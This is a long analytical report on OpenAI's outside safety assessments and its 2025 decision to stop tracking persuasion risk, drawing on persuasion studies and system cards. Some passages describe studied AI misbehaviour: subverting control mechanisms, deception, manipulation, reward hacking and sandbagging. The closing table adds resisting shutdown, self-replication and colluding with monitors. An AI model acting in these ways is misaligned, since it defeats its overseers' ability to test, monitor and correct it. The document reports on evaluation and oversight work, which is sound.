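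The first result was a pilot with four organisations, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI set the pilot's overall direction and said the first assessments would focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", to complement its safety cases (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The assessors have different amounts of freedom within that scope.

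METR has the clearest control over what it investigates. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities, but within the selected run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess the company's monitoring systems.

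Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions:

- whether training gives models an incentive for subversion
- whether evaluations can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
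- whether reasoning about it would be detectable

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the work will show how well those tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, study transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and use some of their own tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

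Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Apollo Research accepted similar redactions, provided OpenAI could not request one merely because a finding was unfavourable. Both groups can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which makes a missing result easier to interpret than under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement.

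Critics focused on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She valued interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

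OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Ahmad said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's and that it planned a more complete assessment in early 2027.

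EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot. The narrower pilot could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models might act against users.

### Manipulation by a model and persuasion on request

People arguing over access have said little about which subjects are tested. As OpenAI and the participants describe them, none of the four assessments measures how well a model can persuade people when a user asks it to. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest but addresses a different question.

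Transluce lists manipulation, along with deception and reward hacking, as something OpenAI's alignment tests should detect. The concern is a model's own tendency to manipulate people, often called its propensity. An evaluator might give a model an ordinary job, such as handling requests to cancel a subscription, and then read the transcripts for false claims or emotional pressure that nobody asked for. Transluce will mostly assess whether OpenAI's tests of this kind work well, rather than run its own.

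The 2023 persuasion category was mainly about capability. In a test such as the one with political articles, the model does what the user wants, and anyone harmed would be a third party who reads the result.

A model might never mislead the person it is talking to, yet write very effective propaganda for anyone who asks. Training it not to manipulate people unprompted would not necessarily reduce that skill, and a model that follows instructions faithfully may be more useful to a propagandist. So even a reassuring report from Transluce would be weak evidence about the capability that OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025.

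## Whether persuasion is a severe enough risk to track

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it judged that the risk falls outside its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure was the same in 2023, when persuasion was on the list, so OpenAI evidently changed its mind about persuasion more than it changed the definition. Meanwhile, researchers, many of them at UK AISI, have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how well AI models persuade.

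### The persuasion scale of 2023

OpenAI's first framework defined most levels of its persuasion scale by a kind of human persuasion that a model might match. The reasoning was that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it usually takes people a lot of effort. A model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
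|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Would help biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams, much like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
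| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

An experiment can test for Medium directly by comparing a model's persuasiveness with that of randomly chosen people. High is much harder to test. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent" or give an example, and someone who changes a whole country usually has followers, a reputation and years in which to repeat the message. A test of a single conversation cannot measure those advantages, so a model could be more persuasive than every professional in a laboratory test and still fall short of High.

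### How well current models persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

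The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to persuade, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But claims were less accurate when models were told to use information. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to explain the added persuasion, because a model told to invent information did no better than one told to use real facts.

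An earlier experiment had suggested that personal details mattered more. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated US political and social issues in short timed rounds, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without them, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. But in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* because they had miscalculated the comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the study no longer shows that the details helped.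 The study measured only immediate changes of opinion, in a survey after the debate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates rather than policies. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

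For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with either a human or an AI, without telling them which. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The best could win up to £1,000. The table gives the shift on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral conversation.

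| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

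Most of the effect was temporary. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A much smaller share of the effect remained than in the 2025 check, which was done after one month.

On the 2023 scale, these results put current models above Medium, but no experiment has tested whether they reach High. They are far from Critical, since about half the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to an AI.

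### What a shift of some points implies

A ten-point shift is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. In the 2026 contests, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But people expressed these views in a survey minutes later, with nothing at stake.

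Attitudes also don't reliably predict what people will do. Burtell and Woodside argued in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that persuasion is most dangerous when it changes attitudes, because attitudes reflect how people really act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this link in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). After a conversation with an AI, 14,779 UK adults had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Those the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people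 who did not yet support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did.

A developer that measures only attitudes could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise sympathisers. But the actions in these studies required little commitment. In the final contest of 2026, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, three times as much as professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Nobody has shown comparable effects on large donations, refusal of medical treatment or acts of violence.

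The effect of a campaign also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot talks to 2% of voters and changes the votes of one in ten of them. One voter in 500 then switches, and the margin between two candidates moves by 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close election. An article from Bocconi University points out that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections, but a campaign would have to reach those millions. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average. The experiments avoided the problem of reaching people by paying them to take part, but few voters would spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a campaign's chatbot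 unpaid.

However, companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. A developer could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Regular users have many conversations with a chatbot, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the persuasive effect.

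A catastrophe might require a model to persuade only one person, such as an employee with access to dangerous material or an auditor deciding whether a model is safe. It would then not matter how many people the model could reach, and average effects on survey volunteers are poor evidence of whether it could persuade that one person.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

The first criterion, plausibility, requires only that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets it, since it could lead to severe harm through a campaign against vaccination during an epidemic, fraud on a huge scale, or the election of a government that then starts a war. Each path has several steps at which other people could prevent the harm, but so do biological threat models. It is less clear whether persuasion makes sense as a separate category. The essay *Risks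 from AI persuasion* describes it as useful for understanding existential risk but leaves open whether to treat it as its own threat, as an example of the difficulty of aligning AI, or as a general influence on how the world changes.

An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model's release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues collected data from 8,000 people in six days, which suggests that time need not be the obstacle. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release, long enough for an experiment of that size. The cost is also modest. The study paid about £12 an hour, so if each session took 15 minutes, wages came to roughly £24,000 before bonuses and fees. Confidentiality would be harder to manage, since the developer would have to show an unreleased model to thousands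 of strangers.

OpenAI also requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and persuasion meets this requirement less well. Researchers can precisely measure an immediate change of opinion, but that change doesn't predict action well, and finding out whether it lasts takes months. Persuasion therefore qualifies if a test only has to measure the ability well, but probably not if the results have to track the potential for severe harm.

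The experiments do not show that current models could cause harm on the scale required to count as severe. Whether future models could do so depends partly on how one adds up smaller harms. A fraud that cost 200 million people $1,000 each would pass the dollar threshold, although no single loss would be a catastrophe. OpenAI does not say how to count such a case, but in cybersecurity it treats a higher volume of existing attacks as a possible route to severe harm. If it applied the same reasoning to scams, the case for tracking persuasion would be stronger.

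The case for calling the risk net new is fairly strong, because OpenAI's test covers the cost and scale of an outcome as well as its nature. Propaganda and fraud are old, but in 2021 nobody could buy thousands of simultaneous conversations at the level of a champion debater, and the researchers paid each professional canvasser £140 an hour for the 2026 contests. The price and volume of AI persuasion are more novel than its lasting effect, since the AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points by the follow-up.

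Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion usually works gradually, and its effects decay, which suggests that many people return to their earlier views without any intervention. That helps only if they do so before they act, because a vote still counts after the voter's opinion has changed back, and a donor does not recover the money. In the charity experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but the charity still had the first donation. If elections continue, other voters and institutions can correct some mistakes at the next one.

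Mowshowitz thought this last criterion was the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out, and he rejected it. He argued that people might be unable to stop or reverse the persuasion because the model would have persuaded them not to. This objection is serious for a model near the Critical level, but it applies much less to current models, whose influence mostly fades within months.

### The reactions of April 2025

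Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear weapons and agreed that OpenAI and society could deal with Medium persuasion risks outside the framework. He objected to treating the higher levels the same way. He wrote that no response by society could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and he doubted that such a response would work even at High. He expected irreversible influence to become a problem well below Critical. In his earlier post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he had complained that the Critical thresholds in general seemed too high.

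His argument depends on models eventually becoming that persuasive, and the evidence for this is mixed. The 2025 experiments imply that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds only about 1.6 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains from size shrink as models grow, at least for single written messages. An AI that only matches a champion debater when it writes at human speed also shows no sign of the uncanny power over people that Critical implies. These results make a steady climb to Critical look unlikely, though they cannot rule out reaching it through a different method of persuasion.

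The critics Goldman and Kahn quoted were mostly concerned with more immediate dangers. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework "another example of the technology sector's hubris". She argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. She objects partly to OpenAI's measure of harm, because it leaves out serious damage to individuals unless thousands die or are gravely injured.

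Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, considered the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, but offered no evidence about its motives. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

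### The case for a narrow list

The anonymous researcher who doubted that persuasion could be tested before release also defended dropping it as a risk category. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to handle disinformation through its terms of service, and he called persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a biological or cyber attack.

Persuasion has both good and harmful uses, which makes it hard to handle in a framework built on safeguards. Dangerous requests in biology are a fairly narrow set that a developer can block, but persuasion has no such set. The ability that might help a propagandist has also raised money for Save the Children, and other researchers have used chatbot conversations to make people doubt conspiracy theories. If OpenAI had kept the category and a model had reached High, it is hard to say what the company should have blocked.

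Holding back a model might not achieve much either, because a propagandist whom OpenAI turned away could download an open model and make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a small open model by adding a second model that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

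Political scientists have their own reasons to expect modest effects. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. On this view, AI will mostly reinforce how people already behave. If so, work on persuasion takes a safety team's time away from pathogens and cyberattacks, where one successful attack could kill thousands. This argument became stronger in 2026, when OpenAI issued its first Critical rating in cybersecurity.

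### Danger now and early warning

These arguments make a good case that persuasion is not catastrophic today, but they do not settle whether a company should stop measuring it in a framework meant to give early warning. In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion in what it described as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. It also planned to forecast how each risk would develop, so that it would have time to prepare.

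OpenAI did not require a risk to be severe already in order to track it. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but it continued to track both. Within a year and a half it had rated models High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had stopped testing because its models did not yet pose severe risks, it would have stopped shortly before it needed the results.

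In Goldman and Kahn's article, Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. OpenAI could answer that biology has a credible route to mass death and persuasion does not, but that is a prediction, and the company would need measurements to notice if it was wrong.

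Such measurements can detect increases in persuasiveness that a forecast based only on model size would miss. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims. OpenAI's later training must have caused the change, but the researchers could not see what that training involved.

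Hackenburg and colleagues published this comparison in July 2025, more than three months after the newer version came out, which was too late to give warning before its release. The experiments also suggest watching for three results: a model that beats experts even at human speed, effects that build up over repeated conversations, and success in getting people to do something that requires a sacrifice.

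OpenAI could have kept a narrow list of Tracked Categories and still made persuasion a Research Category. Mowshowitz reported getting a recommendation to do at least this when he asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the company's reasoning, but a chatbot's output is weak evidence. The framework's text is better evidence, because it requires only that a Research Category have the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI treats social engineering as a possible step in a cyberattack. Social engineering relies on persuasion, so the ability to persuade people can contribute to severe harm even if it never causes any directly.

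## What replaced persuasion testing at OpenAI

Until early 2025, OpenAI tested its models for persuasion and published the scores. It described these tests in the system cards for GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1, GPT-4.5 and deep research, an agent that researches questions on the web. It rated all four Medium, the highest level at which its 2023 framework allowed a release. The tests changed from card to card, and those published for GPT-4.5 no longer involved people.

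### The tests and their scores

Of these tests, only the GPT-4o experiments measured whether people changed their minds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it as a chatbot about political topics. OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which put its text just over OpenAI's preset Medium threshold.

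OpenAI tested the voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Recorded clips of GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of humans, and live conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for conversations and -0.72% for clips. OpenAI rated the voice version Low. It played participants clips arguing for the other side to limit any lasting influence.

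For o1, OpenAI (2024) reported four different tests:

- The first used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored its replies and those of Reddit users from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness.
- In a test of political writing, people compared two short social media messages for the same side, each by a different model, and chose the more persuasive one.
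- In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100.
- In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, and wins only if GPT-4o cannot guess the word afterwards.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers three of these tests. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI (2025) reported results for GPT-4.5 on only the two games between models.

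| Model | Reddit replies | Political messages | MakeMePay: conversations ending in a payment | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 80th to 90th percentile of human replies | Preferred to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time, in a version without safety training | 27% | About 20% better than GPT-4o |
| Deep research (February 2025) | 80th to 90th percentile | Not reported | 36% | 24% |
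| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Not reported | Not reported | 57% | 72% |

In the Reddit test, a randomly chosen reply from the model had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI would have called anything above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman. The raters judged how persuasive each reply was, but nobody measured whether the replies changed the raters' views. Sherwood News also pointed out that Reddit isn't a representative community, citing a 2016 survey in which 71% of its users were male.

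The two games are even harder to relate to human behaviour, because the target is always GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 ranked first by how often it was paid, because it learned to ask for very little, such as $2 or $3 of the $100. Deep research was paid less often but ranked first by amount, taking 21% of all the money available. OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that success at the codeword game seemed to correlate with a model's intelligence. But two months later, deep research did worse at it than GPT-4o, while o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, won 62% of its games.

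In both February cards, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real campaigns also depend on how someone personalises a message, distributes it and repeats it over time. It added that the influence operations it had found on its own platform often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". None of its published tests after GPT-4o could detect either. Less than seven weeks after the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI dropped the category. Dissatisfaction with the tests may have contributed, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason. OpenAI had already run a better test, the GPT-4o voice study, which used real participants and a follow-up survey.

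### What the ratings changed

OpenAI held back none of the four models over persuasion. Persuasion was GPT-4o's only risk rated above Low, so it alone determined the model's overall rating. OpenAI kept o1 below High because its writing was about as persuasive as people's but did not outperform the best human writers. For deep research, OpenAI noted that the agent was slow, expensive to run and limited in how many queries it accepted, so anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would probably choose another model. That argument is more about cost than skill, so it would weaken as such agents became cheaper.

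The ratings did lead to new safeguards. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its protections, focusing on persuasion and CBRN threats, "given these risks recently rose to Medium". It trained o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks and did more to find and suspend people who misused its models for persuasion. For deep research, OpenAI also listed targeted investigations of suspected influence operations, extremism and improper political activity. OpenAI later abolished the low and medium levels, saying they had no operational role. That is hard to reconcile with its own account that reaching Medium prompted action, even though the level did not block anything.

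The public got less warning from the published scores than OpenAI got from the tests. GPT-4o's text version was already available when OpenAI published the model's card in August 2024, and Pro subscribers had deep research before OpenAI released the card for it. In both cases, readers could use the results to understand a model already in use, but the results came too late for them to object before its release.

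### Whether outsiders tested persuasion

The four cards name no outside organisation that measured how well a model persuades people. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that an internal team had created GPT-4o's evaluations under the framework, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*. Members of the public took part in OpenAI's studies as subjects and raters, but had no say in the design or the conclusions.

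The closest thing to outside persuasion testing was the work of individual experts. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, and their fields included persuasion, political science and disinformation. They got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories, and some worried that an emotive voice would make such claims more convincing. OpenAI responded by citing persuasion studies that it, not the red-teamers, had conducted.

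Apollo Research tested a related ability in GPT-4o. Some of its tasks required the model to create or exploit false beliefs in others, and the model showed only weak ability to do so. However, Apollo was looking for signs of scheming, and it ran these tests after the text version of GPT-4o had been released.

The outside testing of o1 that OpenAI described covered deception, AI research, cyberattacks and content that breaks OpenAI's rules. Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests, tested whether people could get violent content, self-harm content or malicious code from the model. The US and UK safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the system card. Outside testers of deep research focused on privacy, disallowed content and dangerous advice. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused difficult prompts from earlier red-teaming instead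 of commissioning a new round. METR tested that model for autonomy, and Apollo tested it for scheming.

OpenAI had hardly any outside testing of persuasion to give up in April 2025. It dropped an internal test tied to a release rule, the published rating based on that test, and its 2023 framework's promise of an independent audit. The promise mattered because an auditor could have challenged weaknesses in the tests. In February 2025, for example, an auditor might have asked why OpenAI was rating persuasion without any human participants.

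### The record after April 2025

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to an international reporting scheme, came out the same day as the revised framework and already reflected the new approach. It gave chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks as examples of what OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations cover. It discussed political persuasion under election integrity, as something OpenAI's rules forbid and its models refuse.

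Persuasion no longer has a threshold, so if OpenAI still reported a persuasion score, readers would have no published limit to compare it with. They also could not assume that the next system card would repeat the test.

The outside testing OpenAI has described since then mostly covers other risks. None of the five organisations that tested o3 reported work on changing people's opinions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, attempts to evade oversight, laboratory experiment planning and cyberattacks. It presented these as key areas, so the list may not be complete. Still, the list resembles the one for o1, which dates from when persuasion was a category. This supports the view that the revision changed OpenAI's own obligations more than it changed outside testing.

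OpenAI has continued to involve outsiders in a related subject, the emotional effects of its products. It reported in the GPT-4o card that some early users spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it; one said, "This is our last day together." When it dropped persuasion as a category, OpenAI said it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. By November 2025, it had a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being to advise it.

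This work overlaps with persuasion because a user who depends on a chatbot may be easier to influence, but it mainly concerns harm to that user, not what a propagandist could do with the model. An advisory council is different from an evaluator, who tests a particular model before release and reports a result.

### What OpenAI's other measures catch

OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, usage rules, misuse investigations and work on content provenance when it dropped persuasion as a risk category. Much of this was already in place. OpenAI had joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024 and trained o1 to refuse political persuasion by that December. These measures had supplemented the persuasion tests, and OpenAI kept them after dropping the category.

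OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* lists a covert Iranian influence operation among the abuses of its models that the company disrupted in 2024. OpenAI published its findings on the operation on 16 August, eight days after the GPT-4o system card.

OpenAI's usage rules gave it grounds to act against users who campaigned politically with its tools or built tools that impersonate candidates or local governments, both of which were prohibited according to its April 2025 HAIP report. Such rules may deter an open campaign or a consultancy with a reputation to protect, but a covert foreign operation has little reason to obey them. The rules are public, but outsiders cannot see how many people break them or how consistently OpenAI enforces them.

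Refusals can stop an operator who asks openly for propaganda. The released version of o1 refused so thoroughly in OpenAI's test of political messages that the company had no score to report. But an operator can disguise the purpose by asking for a news article or a translation and adding the political use later. Determined users may also get past the refusals directly. In an OpenAI test, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers only 51% of the time on prompts chosen for their difficulty from the red-teaming of o3-mini, which covered illicit advice, extremism, self-harm and political persuasion. OpenAI gave no separate figure for political persuasion, so the model's refusals in that area may be stronger or weaker.

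Training a model to refuse political persuasion also does little about persuasion for other purposes. Deep research, for example, played the con artist in MakeMePay without refusing, although the scenario was obviously a game and does not show that the model would help a real fraudster. Outsiders can verify refusals more easily than most of OpenAI's other safeguards, because they can send requests to the public product and count how many it rejects.

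OpenAI uses investigations to find campaigns that its rules and refusals did not prevent. Investigations also provide information that laboratory tests cannot, such as how an operation distributes its messages and whether it targets the same people repeatedly. OpenAI learned from them that its persuasion tests were missing repeated exposure and emotional reliance. A good investigations team would probably reduce the harm from existing models more than another round of the codeword game would. In 2026, OpenAI argued explicitly that monitoring suits manipulation better than testing does.

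But an investigation can only find misuse that has left traces on OpenAI's systems, so it misses operators who use another company's model or run an open one on their own computers. It also begins after people have started using a model, so it cannot show before release that a new model is much more persuasive than the last. The Iranian case was a success for OpenAI's investigators, but it doesn't show how many similar operations they missed.

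Outsiders can only partly check these reports. If OpenAI names the websites or social media accounts involved, other researchers can examine what the operation posted and how people responded. They cannot examine the prompts or search for operations that OpenAI overlooked. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection, and only OpenAI has the data to tell which. The company says it shares threat intelligence with governments, civil society and other companies, but it chooses what to share and publish.

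Content provenance would have been the least effective measure against an operation of this kind. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a record of where a file came from, to images from DALL·E 3 and videos from Sora, and it has put audio watermarks in its experimental voice model. It described the metadata as a signal of trust when "retained by non-adversarial users", but an influence operation has good reason to remove it. OpenAI also mentioned no equivalent for text, the medium in which it had found GPT-4o most persuasive.

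Provenance labels are most useful to honest publishers, who can show that a picture is genuine or disclose that it came from a model. Anyone with the right software can check a label that is still attached. But the election experiments with chatbots showed that people can still be persuaded by something they know came from an AI. A label is even less informative to ChatGPT users, who already know they are talking to a machine.

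OpenAI is right that much of the danger from persuasion comes from how people distribute what a model writes. But none of these measures shows how persuasive a model is before its release. The old tests were meant to show this, though they did it badly, and improving them would not have required OpenAI to drop any of its other measures.

### What outsiders can do with a released model

Once a model is public, academics can recruit participants and run their own persuasion experiments without a role in OpenAI's framework. The largest studies of AI persuasion have used OpenAI's models this way. Their methods are often better than the ones OpenAI dropped, because they measure participants' own opinions and sometimes measure them again months later. OpenAI has also open-sourced MakeMePay, so anyone can repeat that test on a newer model.

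This independent work is the best argument that little was lost in April 2025. Academics choose their own questions and can publish results about a public model without OpenAI's approval. They may well learn more about how AI changes opinions in general than an evaluator who has a few weeks with a version that OpenAI is about to replace.

However, they cannot give a warning before release. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run the experiment and analysed the results, millions of people may be using the model. OpenAI also updates models after release, so an outside team could publish a sound result about one version just as OpenAI replaces it with another. In the political message test, the latest GPT-4o in production was more persuasive than o1. OpenAI noted that this version took more account of users' preferences, though it did not establish that this made the messages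 more persuasive.

Refusals cause a different problem, because an academic who repeated the political message test on the public version of o1 would mostly have measured its willingness to answer. OpenAI got its 47.1% from an internal version without the additional safety training. Refusals have not stopped academics from studying other models, including GPT-4o, and a clever prompt may avoid them. But a low score could then mean that the model is unpersuasive or that the prompt did not bring out its full ability. OpenAI gives testers in biology and cybersecurity versions with fewer safeguards for this reason, and a persuasion tester would need the same.

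Academics also lack OpenAI's usage data. They can measure the effect of one conversation, or pay volunteers to have several, but they cannot see how often ordinary users discuss politics with ChatGPT or whether they return to the subject. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its own tests were weak on repeated exposure. It has records of users' conversations, but it would still have to survey users to find out whether those conversations had changed their views.

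## Risks moved to a research class: autonomy, sandbagging and nuclear weapons

Outsiders have continued to test OpenAI's models for autonomy and sandbagging, two of the five risks in its Research Categories, even though OpenAI promises independent evaluation only for its Tracked Categories. METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for both risks in the summer of 2025, and a year later Apollo and UK AISI looked for deception and rule-breaking in GPT-6 Astra. Self-replication has had less attention since OpenAI moved it to the Research Categories, and OpenAI has apparently never named an outside body that tested its models for nuclear risk.

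| Research Category | What it covers | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
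| Sandbagging | Performing very differently in a safety test than in real use, so that the test is no longer valid | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or planting flaws in safeguard code | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards withstand this |
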